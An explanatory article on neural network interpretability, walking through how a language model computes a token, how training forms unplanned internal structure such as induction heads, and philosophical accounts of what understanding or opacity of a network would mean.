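# Why the internal computations of neural networks are poorly understood although the networks can be trained to work

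## What a neural network calculates to produce one word

An artificial neural network is a mathematical procedure that turns one list of numbers into another through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Engineers use neural networks to recognise images, translate documents and predict the shapes of proteins. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are also neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are stored numbers that stay fixed while people use the network. A large model has billions of parameters, sometimes a trillion. An automatic procedure called training, not a person, sets their values by adjusting them until the outputs are good.

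The method works very well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reports that language models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. But the people who build these models mostly cannot explain how they produce a given answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research on this problem, attributes it to the fact that people specify how a model learns, but not what it learns. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it. Researchers have tried to look inside networks since at least the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn recognisable concepts. The branch of this work that now tries to explain a network's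 behaviour from its internal parts is called mechanistic interpretability.

A language model gives a probability to everything that could come next in a text. The arithmetic is simple and openly known, and the unfinished sentence "At the baseball game she swung the bat and hit the" is enough to show nearly all of it.

### From text to lists of numbers

The first step is to cut the text into tokens. A token is a string of characters that occurs often enough in writing to have its own entry in a fixed list. It may be a word, a punctuation mark or a fragment with no meaning of its own. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer (the program that does the cutting) splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The split doesn't follow the word's linguistic structure because the tokenizer works from statistics about which characters appear together. The tokenizer then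 replaces the three pieces with their numbers in the list: 359, 71 and 66291.

Those numbers only identify rows in a large table of parameters, which has one row for each token in the list. The next step, the embedding, fetches the row for each token of the sentence. Each row is a vector, or long list of numbers. For Mistral Large 3, a language model that the French company Mistral AI released in December 2025, the model directory ApX lists 131,072 possible tokens and vectors of 7,168 numbers, so this table alone contains about 940 million parameters.

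At this stage the row for "bat" is the same in a sentence about baseball and in a sentence about caves. Keller and Eisenmann suggest thinking of it as a record of the token's potential meanings, with some of its content related to sports and some to animals. The information needed to tell which meaning applies has to come from the other words.

### How information moves between words

Earlier language networks processed text one word at a time and kept a running summary in a single vector of fixed size. Over a long document, new material overwrote old, and connections between distant passages were lost. The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues published in 2017 and which all modern large language models use, keeps a separate vector for every token and lets the calculation at each position draw directly on the positions before it. It can also process the words of a passage in parallel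 during training, which made it practical to train on huge quantities of text from the internet.

A transformer is a stack of layers, 61 of them in Large 3 according to ApX. Each layer changes every vector twice. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward step transforms each vector on its own. Each step adds its result to the incoming vector, so the vector for "bat" stays 7,168 numbers long while its contents change 122 times. All the numbers that the network calculates in this process are called activations. Unlike the parameters, which are the same for every sentence, activations are calculated anew each time.

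Attention works like this. The program multiplies the vector at each position by three tables of parameters and obtains three shorter vectors, which engineers call the query, the key and the value. To update "bat", it takes the query from "bat" and compares it with the key at each position up to and including its own, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high total means a close match. Suppose, with invented numbers and leaving out most of the sentence, that the totals come to 2 for "baseball", 1 for "swung" and 0 for "the". A function named softmax turns them into shares that add up to one. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each total, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum:

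- "baseball": 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67
- "swung": 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.24
- "the": 1 / 11.11 = 0.09

The program then mixes the value vectors from the three positions in these proportions, so two thirds of the mixture comes from "baseball". It multiplies the mixture by another table of parameters and adds the result to the vector for "bat". Keller and Eisenmann write that after a few such steps, the vector may have lost the features that relate to animals. They offer this as an illustration of what attention can do, not a measurement on a particular model.

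A layer makes many of these comparisons in parallel, each with its own query, key and value tables. Engineers call each set of tables a head, and ApX lists 128 heads per layer for Large 3. The calculation also accounts for the distance between two tokens, since otherwise the calculation for the last word would have the same inputs in "she hit the ball" and "the ball hit she".

### One neuron by hand

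The feed-forward step consists of neurons. A neuron in this sense is a small piece of arithmetic, only loosely inspired by the cells of the brain. It multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter, adds up the products, adds one further parameter (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function *f*. For three inputs:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + b)$$

If the inputs are 0.5, −1 and 2, the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6, and the bias is −0.4, then the products are 0.4, −0.3 and 1.2. They add up to 1.3, and adding the bias gives 0.9. A common choice for *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's activation is 0.9. If the third input were 0.2 instead of 2, the third product would be 0.12 and the total −0.18, so the activation would be 0 and the neuron would contribute nothing.

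A network needs that cut-off at zero, or something like it, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Without *f*, any number of stacked layers could do no more than a single layer. The bend in *f* lets a stack of simple units respond to combinations of inputs, and so approximate almost any relation between input and output.

Neurons in a current model differ from this one mostly in size. Each neuron in Large 3 has 7,168 inputs, while the example has three. ApX also lists a more elaborate function, SwiGLU, in which a neuron calculates two weighted sums and multiplies one by a smoothly curved function of the other. The model then uses another table of parameters to turn all the neurons' activations back into a vector of 7,168 numbers for the next layer.

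Most of the largest open models reduce computation with a design called a mixture of experts. The neurons in a layer are divided into groups, called "experts". For each token, a small extra calculation scores the groups, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores. Large 3 has 128 of these groups in a layer, each with 4,096 neurons. It runs four of them for each token, plus a shared group that always runs, so 20,480 of the layer's roughly 528,000 neurons are used. Across all layers, the model computes around 1.2 million neuron activations for a single token.

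### The last step

After the final layer, the program takes the vector at the last position, which in the example belongs to the final "the", just before the gap. It multiplies this vector by one more table, which has a row for each possible token, and gets 131,072 scores, one per token. Softmax, the same function as in attention, turns the scores into probabilities. For this sentence, "ball" should get a high probability and "appiness" an extremely low one, though never exactly zero.

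The network's calculation ends with that list of probabilities. A few lines of ordinary code then pick a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, and add it to the end of the text. The network runs again for each further token, so a word split into three tokens, such as "unhappiness", takes three runs. The program stores the keys and values from earlier positions, so each new run needs a full calculation only for the newest token.

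### Counting the operations

The neuron worked by hand had three weights and needed three multiplications and three additions (two to sum the products and one to add the bias). A network uses nearly all its parameters in the same way, multiplying each by a number and adding the product to a running total, so it performs about two operations per parameter per token. In a mixture of experts, this count includes only the parameters used for that token, which developers call the active parameters.

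Mistral's newest large model, Large 4, is a good example, although sources differ on its exact size. Mistral AI's documentation page, *Mistral Large 4*, describes it as an open-weight mixture of experts and gives no parameter counts. When the company opened a preview on 6 October 2026, Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reported a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral put the parameters online on 29 October, and news.at's *Mistral Large 4* cites about 52 billion active parameters from the technical summary that accompanies the download.

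Neither outlet explains the difference of 3 billion, which may depend on which parameters are counted. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* lists 6 billion active parameters for a smaller model, or 8 billion with the embedding and output tables. For the predecessor, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) lists 41 billion active parameters out of 675 billion, and NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* attributes 2.5 billion of those 41 billion to a separate component that processes images. Including either the tables or an image component in only one of the counts could produce a gap of about 3 billion.

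| Model | Active parameters | Operations per token (two per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3 | 41 billion | 82 billion |
| Large 4, preview figure | 49 billion | 98 billion |
| Large 4, release figure | 52 billion | 104 billion |

Large 4 needs roughly 100 billion operations to produce one token. A person doing one operation every second, without sleep, would need more than three thousand years. This figure is typical for a model of this size. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, another open model with about a trillion parameters, has 42 billion active parameters and so needs 84 billion operations per token.

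The rule has gaps, and the largest is the comparing and mixing inside attention. Those operations multiply activations by other activations, so a count of parameters misses them entirely, and they grow with the length of the text. A rough estimate for Large 3 is possible from the ApX figures. Each of the 128 heads compares vectors of 128 numbers and then mixes vectors of the same length, which comes to about 65,000 operations per layer for every earlier token, or 4 million over 61 layers. After about 20,000 tokens of preceding text, the length of a long magazine article or two, the omitted work is as large as the 82 billion operations that the rule does count. At the model's limit of 256,000 tokens it would be some twelve times larger. (The true numbers will differ, because ApX also lists a compression step in the attention of this model.)

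The rule also omits some smaller calculations, namely the non-linear functions, softmax and the selection of experts. It can also overcount, since the embedding table holds many parameters but the program only copies one row from it, without multiplying. And it covers only arithmetic, although chips that serve a single user often spend more time fetching parameters from memory than multiplying with them. Finally, the computation for a whole answer depends on how many tokens the model generates. Models such as Large 4 can generate a long stretch of intermediate text, their "reasoning", before the reply begins, and each token of it takes as much computation as a visible one.

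### Numbers without names

A program of the ordinary kind can also be very long and perform billions of operations. The difference lies in where its steps came from. Consider a line that a programmer might write for a school:

`final_mark = 0.4 * coursework + 0.6 * exam`

This is a weighted sum, like the neuron's, but here a person chose the weight of 0.6 to make the exam count for more and named the variables after what they stand for. If a pupil asks about a surprising mark, a colleague can find the line and check whether it matches the school's policy. Plenty of real software is tangled and badly documented, and the version that a computer runs has usually lost its variable names, but a person wrote each rule in the original source code, usually for a reason.

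The neuron uses the values 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and −0.4. In a trained network, automatic adjustment sets these values, so nobody has a reason for choosing 0.6 as a programmer would for a number they wrote into a program. The neuron's inputs also have no names. They are identified only by their positions, 1 to 7,168, in a vector that earlier layers compute using more values of the same kind.

Engineers wrote part of a language model themselves, including the fairly short code that runs the transformer. The variables in this code have names such as query, key, layer and expert, which describe places in the calculation but not what ends up there. "Layer 40, expert 17, neuron 2,204" identifies a neuron's exact location without explaining its role. Keller and Eisenmann similarly write that the hardware follows simple rules and the sequence of matrix multiplications is fully defined, but that the purpose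 of single parameters and the overall procedure by which a network arrives at an output are hard to make out.

These computations are poorly understood even though researchers have access to them. Mistral Large 4 is a file of about 610 gigabytes in compressed form that anybody may download and modify, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. For a closed model, only the company has the file, but its own researchers can open it whenever they like. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can print any parameter, run the baseball sentence and record every activation, and get the same numbers (up to rounding) on the next run. Brain scientists have nothing comparable. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* likens the situation to having a perfect map of a person's brain and a separate electrode for every neuron.

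Researchers can change the network's numbers as well as record them. They can alter a parameter permanently, or alter one activation during a single run and see what happens to the output. They can also copy activations between runs. For example, they can record the activations at "bat" in the sentence about baseball, insert them at "bat" in a sentence about caves, and check whether the predicted next word shifts towards sport. However, Quanta Magazine observes that all these numbers are not an explanation, and that they are little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

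Thomas Fel, who studies networks that process images and spent two years as a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute, calls a neural network a "glass box" rather than the usual "black box", because all its weights and geometry are visible. In Harvard Gazette's *'A beautiful puzzle'*, he says, "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet."

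## How training creates structures that nobody designed

Every parameter in a large network starts as a number that nobody picked, usually a random one. Training then changes it many thousands of times, by amounts that nobody looks at, and the network's file stores the final values.

### What people choose

People do make decisions before training starts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients:

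- the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers, heads and neurons
- the data, which for a language model is a huge collection of text
- the task, a formula that scores the network's output against the data
- the learning rule, which turns those scores into changes to the parameters

The learning rule includes the learning rate, which controls the size of each change. It also includes the distribution from which a random number generator draws the starting values.

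None of these choices determines the final value or the role of any parameter. If one of the 128 heads in a layer of Large 3 handles quotation marks, it does so because training happened to give it suitable parameter values.

### One step of training

Training reduces the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If the baseball sentence continues with "ball" and the model gave "ball" a probability of 0.6, the loss for that token is 0.51. At a probability of 0.01, it would be 4.6.

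A network with two weights is small enough to train by hand. It has one input *x* and one hidden neuron, "hidden" because it lies between the input and the output:

$$\text{output} = w_2 \cdot \max(0,\ w_1 x)$$

Suppose the input and the target are 1 and both weights are 0.5. The hidden neuron's activation is then 0.5 and the output is 0.25, which is 0.75 too low. A common loss for numerical targets is half the squared error, here 0.75² / 2 = 0.281.

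One way to measure a weight's effect on the loss is to change the weight slightly. Raising *w₁* from 0.5 to 0.501 lowers the loss by about 0.000375, so the slope of the loss with respect to *w₁* is −0.375. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each parameter. Measuring it this way takes a separate run of the network for every parameter, which is impractical for a network with 675 billion parameters.

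Backpropagation finds all the slopes with one run forwards and one backwards. It applies the chain rule of calculus, starting at the output:

1. The slope for the output is the output minus the target, 0.25 − 1 = −0.75.
2. The output is *w₂* times the hidden activation, so the slope for *w₂* is −0.75 × 0.5 = −0.375.
3. The slope for the hidden activation is −0.75 × *w₂*, which is also −0.375.
4. The hidden activation is *w₁* times the input, so the slope for *w₁* is −0.375 × 1 = −0.375.

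In a deep network, the calculation continues this way, layer by layer, back to the input. The backward pass takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

Gradient descent then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by its slope times the learning rate η:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \times \text{slope}$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, both weights become 0.5 + 0.0375 = 0.5375. The output rises to 0.289 and the loss falls from 0.281 to 0.253. In a real training run, the program averages the slopes over a batch of examples, changes all the parameters at once, and repeats this with the next batch.

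Even in this tiny network, the final weights depend on the starting weights as well as the task. Any two positive weights that multiply to 1 give a perfect answer, because the loss depends only on their product. If both weights start at 0.5, they both end at 1. If they start at 0.25 and 1, the first output is again 0.25, but training ends near 0.80 and 1.25. If *w₁* starts at −0.5, the hidden neuron's activation is zero, so both slopes are zero and training never changes either weight.

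### How small steps add up to structure

The slope for a weight going into a hidden neuron includes a factor for how much the loss would change if that neuron's activation rose. The task affects the weight only through this factor, and no part of the formula specifies what the neuron should represent.

But because training averages the slopes over many examples, it strengthens intermediate quantities that help with many of them, whether or not a person would recognise those quantities. Suppose that one neuron in a language model happens, because of its random starting weights, to be slightly more active in passages about sport. In those passages, a higher activation might raise the probability of words such as "ball" and "pitcher". Four passages might contribute slopes of −0.03, −0.02, −0.04 and +0.01 for one of the neuron's weights. The average is −0.02, so the weight rises a little. If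 this happens over thousands of batches, the neuron comes to respond strongly to sport. Another neuron might respond to some accident of wording that helps in one passage and harms in the next. The slopes for one of its weights might be −0.03, +0.02, +0.04 and −0.03, which average zero, so the weight doesn't change. (These numbers are invented.)

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (1986), the paper that made backpropagation widely known, was largely about this effect. In it, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people and the same relationships. Given a person and a relationship, such as "aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or age. The next layer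 had only six hidden units for the person, too few to give everyone their own. After training, one of the six mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded the person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family, although nobody had specified these features.

These units were easy to read because there were six of them and the researchers knew the family trees. Barez and colleagues describe later examples from less tidy material. In 2015 and 2016, researchers went through the neurons of language networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line.

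A network's loss can fall without new structure forming. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues (2019), in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers multiplied the larger network's output by a small constant, its weights grew and lined up with the three neurons. When they used a large constant, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved from their random starting values. Many tiny changes had added up to a better output without producing any recognisable parts. Theorists call the first kind of training "rich" and the second "lazy". So whether a network forms new internal features can depend on a seemingly unrelated scaling factor.

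Structure can also form suddenly, even though every training step follows the same rule. If both weights of the two-weight network start at 0.01, they change slowly at first, because the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor and both are small. After 30 steps the loss has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.47, but after another 30 it is 0.002.

### Induction heads

The best-known sudden change of this kind in language models involves induction heads, which researchers found only by examining the internal computations of trained models. An induction head is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability that the next word is "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time.

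The mechanism needs two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it, so the vector for "sat" contains information about "cat". In the later layer, this information makes the query from the second "cat" match the key at "sat". The later head then attends strongly to "sat" and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. The mechanism also works with names and words that never occurred together in the training data.

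*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, studies how these heads form by analysing 34 transformers over the course of training. To find induction heads, the researchers gave each model a sequence of random tokens, then the same sequence again. They counted a head if it attended to the token that had come next the first time and its output made that token more likely. Because the tokens were random, the model could not be relying on a memorised phrase.

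They also measured in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of the text. Their score was the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A strongly negative score means the extra 450 tokens helped a lot. The positions 50 and 500 were somewhat arbitrary, but they report that other positions led to the same conclusions.

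In every model with more than one layer, the score improved sharply during a short period early in training. The induction heads and most of the in-context learning appeared in that period. The change was large enough to show up as a bump in the training loss.

Two things that appear together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted too. They also removed single heads from trained models, in more than 50,000 tests. In small models, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They consider this strong causal evidence for small attention-only models. For large models with feed-forward layers, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is mainly correlational, and they call their overall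 case preliminary and indirect.

In a later experiment, training built one solution and then replaced it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer trained on an artificial task in which it had to find the right label earlier in the sequence. The loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed in the second layer, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output of the trained network lowered accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. The same cut did more damage in versions saved earlier in training, which shows that the first-layer heads had contributed to the answer directly before they stopped doing so.

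The two-weight network suggests why induction heads might form abruptly, since each of the two heads is of little use until the other works. But this is only an analogy, and many other things change at the same time in a real transformer. Sudden changes also occur elsewhere. For example, some small networks memorise sums and only much later start to answer new ones correctly.

### Why memorising networks also generalise

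Researchers can describe how an induction head forms, but a more basic question is why a network with enough parameters to memorise its training examples also does well on examples it has never seen.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled "truck". They trained image networks on these labels with the same settings they had used with the correct labels. The networks learned all the random labels, but they were wrong on about 90% of new images, the same error rate as guessing among ten categories. When the researchers randomized only some of the labels, the error on new images rose with the share of random labels.

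The result is a problem for a traditional explanation of why learning works, which relies on limits to what a model can fit. If a model could not have matched arbitrary labels, its success on the real ones is evidence that it has found a real pattern. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of these limits, is based on how well a type of model can fit random labels. The networks could fit them completely, so the measure gives no reason to expect good results on new images. Yet the same networks did give good results when trained with the correct labels.

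Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that other theory, some of it decades old, already covered the case. He argues that what matters is which solutions a model favours among all those it could represent. His example is a polynomial with 150 powers of *x*, fitted by a procedure that penalises every coefficient, with heavier penalties on higher powers. The procedure finds a line when the data lie on one, yet the same polynomial passes through every point when the data are pure noise. Few people find polynomials mysterious, but this one can memorise anything and still doesn't when a simpler solution fits.

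The formal version is a bound on the error rate for new examples. Writing *R* for that rate and *R̂* for the error rate on the *n* training examples, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*P* is a weight given to each possible solution before anyone looks at the data, and it can be larger for simpler solutions. One practical choice halves the weight for each extra bit in the trained network's compressed file. If a network makes no errors on the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and compresses to 1,000 bits, the bound guarantees, with 95% probability, an error rate below about 8% on new images. At 10,000 bits the guarantee weakens to about 26%, and at a million bits the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

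The same formula can guarantee a maximum error rate for a network trained on real labels, but not for one trained on random labels. To reproduce 50,000 random labels from ten categories, a network must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, so it can't be compressed enough for any guarantee. A network trained on real labels can be compressed enough. Wilson cites work by Lotfi and colleagues (2022) that guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

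This is a good answer to the claim that no known theory distinguishes the two cases, but it is a less complete explanation of learning. Researchers have to train the network, compress it and measure the file before they can use the bound in this way, so they can't use it to predict that training will find a compressible solution. Wilson reports evidence that larger networks favour simpler solutions more strongly, but he calls the reason an open question.

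The bound also depends only on the size of the file, not on its contents. Two networks with the same training error and the same compressed size get the same guarantee, even if they work in completely different ways. Wilson writes that neural networks stand apart mainly because they learn internal representations. Most other methods compare inputs in a way someone fixed beforehand, whereas a network can learn, for instance, to give similar activations to faces turned at the same angle, even if the pixels have little in common. He writes that it is not entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this. Established theory can therefore explain why memorising and generalising are compatible without explaining the structures inside the network.

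### When a complete record is not enough

A researcher who has the code, data, settings and starting values can save every weight after every training step. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (June 2026), Stein and Raidl argue that even this researcher lacks an understanding of how the weights develop. They call this "learning opacity" and distinguish it from the more familiar problem of explaining a finished network's answers. They compare training to complex natural systems such as the weather or an animal population.

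One similarity is feedback. In the two-weight example, the slope for *w₁* depends on *w₂*, and each step changes the slopes for the next one. In a large network, the slope for each weight can depend on all the others. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why researchers have no usable formula for calculating a realistic network's final weights from its starting ones. Researchers have to run the training, observe what happens and generalise from a limited number of runs. This work has the usual weaknesses of experiments, including vague concepts, tests that favour the experimenter's preferred result, and findings that nobody can reproduce.

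The result of training also depends on the network's initial weights. Stein and Raidl cite a 2010 study by Glorot and Bengio that compared two ways of drawing these weights, which differed only in the range of the random numbers. For one type of neuron, the test error differed by up to 12%. For comparison, Stein and Raidl note that the winning error rate in ImageNet, the main image-recognition contest, fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017. In another experiment, by He and colleagues (2015), a network learned with one starting distribution and failed to learn at all with another.

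The training data can have equally unexpected effects. In an experiment by Koh and Liang (2017), an imperceptible change to one training image reversed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because removing these properties would change how networks learn. They suspect that there might be no way to reduce opacity except to build interpretable algorithms from the outset.

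Stein and Raidl's examples are persuasive, but the claim that some opacity is irreducible is harder to accept. Weather forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere, while researchers who train a network know its starting weights and equations exactly. Stein and Raidl acknowledge this difference, and also that the precise starting values matter less than the distribution they come from. On their account, researchers cannot anticipate roughly what a setting will do without running the training. Researchers can get better at such predictions. Nobody can calculate the path of every drop in a turbulent pipe, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent from the pipe's width and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

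### Towards a theory of learning

Simon and colleagues use the same comparison with fluids to argue the opposite. Their April 2026 paper proposes a "learning mechanics" that would predict overall quantities of training rather than individual weights. They write that the central challenge is complexity, not opacity. By "opacity" they mean hidden equations, and Stein and Raidl agree that nothing is hidden, so the difference is partly one of vocabulary. They mainly disagree about how much regularity lies beneath the complexity.

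Some regularities are already precise, including one about the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Suppose a weight is a distance *d* from the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*. The slope there is *cd*, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the distance to (1 − η*c*)*d*. If *c* is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on *c* is 20.

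Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when each step uses the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rises to about this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over time. One would instead expect training either to stay well below the limit or to break down above it. Theorists have since explained that the curvature stays near the limit because the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. They have not yet explained why it rises in realistic networks.

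Theory has also begun to replace some of the guesswork that Stein and Raidl describe. Under the usual way of scaling a network's starting weights and updates, the best learning rate changes as the network gets wider. The Maximal Update Parameterization, a method derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks, keeps it nearly constant, so engineers can find a good learning rate on a small network and use it for a large one. Researchers also know that the loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as they increase the computation, the data or the size of the network. But no theory can reliably predict how steep the curve will be before someone measures it.

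A network's random starting point may also matter less than the examples of sensitivity suggest. Simon and colleagues review studies in which networks with different starting points, and even different architectures, developed similar internal representations. If that holds widely, much of what forms inside a network comes from the data rather than from chance differences between training runs. The evidence is not settled, because recent work found that how similar the representations appear depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

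Theorists disagree about how much the training procedure explains. Simon and colleagues expect the answers to come from a close study of how the weights change during training. Wilson points to experiments by Chiang and colleagues (2022), who drew weights at random, without gradient descent, until they found a set with a low loss. The resulting networks did about as well on new examples as trained ones. This suggests that weights that work well on new examples are common among those that fit the training data, although the method would be far too slow for building a large model. The experiments tested performance on new examples, so they don't settle whether gradient descent affects which internal structures form.

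In the 2026 paper, researchers argue for a programme they work on themselves, and they are open about how far it has to go. Their exactly solvable models are much simpler than a transformer, and the researchers can't yet explain why the update rules that developers prefer for language models, such as Adam, work better than plain gradient descent. They also expect their theory to be too low-level to explain on its own what the parts of a network mean, and they compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. One of their ten open problems is to formally define a "feature", the thing that interpretability researchers look for.

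## What it would mean to understand a network

Two people can agree on every fact about Mistral Large 4 and still disagree about whether anyone understands it, because they may mean different things by "understand". Researchers haven't settled on one meaning either. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls mechanistic interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosophy of science for a field that has many interesting results but little agreement on its framework and key concepts.

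Understanding a network can mean at least five things, each with its own test:

| What a person has | Test |
|---|---|
| All the numbers | State any activation from a given run, and get the same value when the network runs again |
| Predictions of behaviour | Forecast the network's answers to new inputs with far less work than running it |
| An explanation of one output | Name what made the difference, say what the output would have been without it, then change it and check |
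| The algorithm behind a class of behaviour | Write an ordinary program, with no training, that could replace the relevant part of the network |
| A guarantee | Prove that the network will never give a certain kind of output for any permitted input |

The prediction test limits how much work the predictor can do, because otherwise anyone with a computer could pass by running the network. Passing the test still doesn't require knowing how the network works inside. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know from experience that it will apologise when they correct it.

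Good predictions are not enough for some purposes. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel 2020) describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, whose software discards all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. A group there considered using deep learning to sort the collisions. Deep learning would be faster, but nobody could reconstruct why the program had kept one collision and discarded another. A physicist who knows only that the program usually keeps the interesting collisions can't tell whether it has just discarded something new.

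The test for knowing an algorithm combines two proposals by neuroscientists. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that a good language for describing trained networks would let people write powerful ones without a learning procedure. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, suggest that people understand part of a system when they can describe it accurately enough for a synthetic component to replace it. Both proposals concern a level between the hardware and the task. The neuroscientist David Marr called this the algorithmic level, the procedure by which a system represents and solves a problem. As Keller and Eisenmann point out, people know the hardware of a language model and chose its training objective, so most of the difficulty lies at this middle level.

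A guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. Mistral Large 3 has 131,072 tokens, so there are about 2 × 10¹⁰² possible prompts of just 20 tokens, too many to test. Some guarantees don't require understanding the network. If a programmer deletes a token from the list that the program picks from, the model will never print that token. But people also want to know that a model will never help anyone build a weapon, which can't be expressed as a ban on certain tokens.

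A good record doesn't guarantee that a network is reliable either. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes two kinds of error that scientists find hard to anticipate. A network may classify medical images as "cancer" using non-medical information accidentally left in the picture. A change to a few pixels, too small for a person to notice, may also worsen a network's performance.

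Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that scientists can establish that an opaque method is reliable, provided that other methods independently check its results. This is a good reason to trust a network where such checks exist. But a reliable method in this sense only has to give the right result consistently enough under certain conditions, so its reliability does not guarantee that it will never fail.

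### A clerk with unlimited time

Suppose a clerk does all of Large 4's calculations on paper for the sentence "At the baseball game she swung the bat and hit the". The clerk never dies, tires or makes a mistake. At one operation per second and one token per word, the work takes about 35,000 years. The clerk sees the tokens only as numbers, because anyone who could read the words would guess "ball" without the network.

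At the end, the clerk has a score for every token and a huge pile of paper recording every number in the calculation. The clerk can look up the activation of any neuron, but can't predict the scores for a different sentence without doing the whole calculation again.

The clerk also cannot explain the output. Suppose that the high score for "ball" came mainly from a few attention heads that brought information from "baseball" to later positions. The clerk did the multiplications for those heads along with about a trillion other operations, and nothing on the paper marks them as important. The clerk could change the numbers at "baseball", repeat the calculation and compare the scores, as a researcher would on a computer, but only after somebody had thought of that experiment.

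The clerk doesn't know the algorithm, for much the same reason. The clerk could work through both heads of an induction mechanism without noticing that together they continue a repeated pattern. Finishing the calculation for one input also doesn't guarantee anything about how the network behaves on others. The clerk therefore has only one of the five things in the table, the numbers.

Someone who understands multiplication can say, before working out 4,817 × 6,293, that the answer is around 30 million and ends in 1. They also know that replacing 4,817 with 4,818 would add exactly 6,293. They need to do the full calculation only to get every digit.

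*Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) describes a similar thought experiment about computer simulations. "Super-scientist Susan" knows every relevant detail of a simulation's computations and has checked them all. In Beisbart's view, she may still not grasp how the computations are connected, for example that a variable is above 1 because, one step earlier, it was already above 0.8 and two others were each above 0.1. She may also be unable to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently.

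The missing connections are a weaker objection in the clerk's case, because the clerk knows why each neuron has its value, having just added up the products that gave it. But a trillion such reasons don't combine into one that a person could use. The more serious gap is that the clerk can't answer "what if" questions without doing another calculation, while the person who understands multiplication can.

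### What "opaque" means

Philosophers call a process opaque when people can't understand it in this way. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the most influential definition. A process is epistemically opaque (opaque with respect to knowledge) to a person X at time t if and only if X "does not know at t all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity in this sense is relative to a person, so a program may be opaque to someone new to it but not to the person who wrote it.

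Whether Large 4 is opaque to the clerk depends on which elements are relevant. If the relevant elements are the individual multiplications, the network is essentially opaque to ordinary people, who don't live long enough to check them, but not to the clerk. If they include facts such as "these two heads continue repeated patterns", it is opaque to the clerk too. Humphreys writes only that relevance depends on the kind of process, but he quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg that fits the clerk well. Someone who used a computer to follow every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape, and no way to recognise turbulence or temperature in it.

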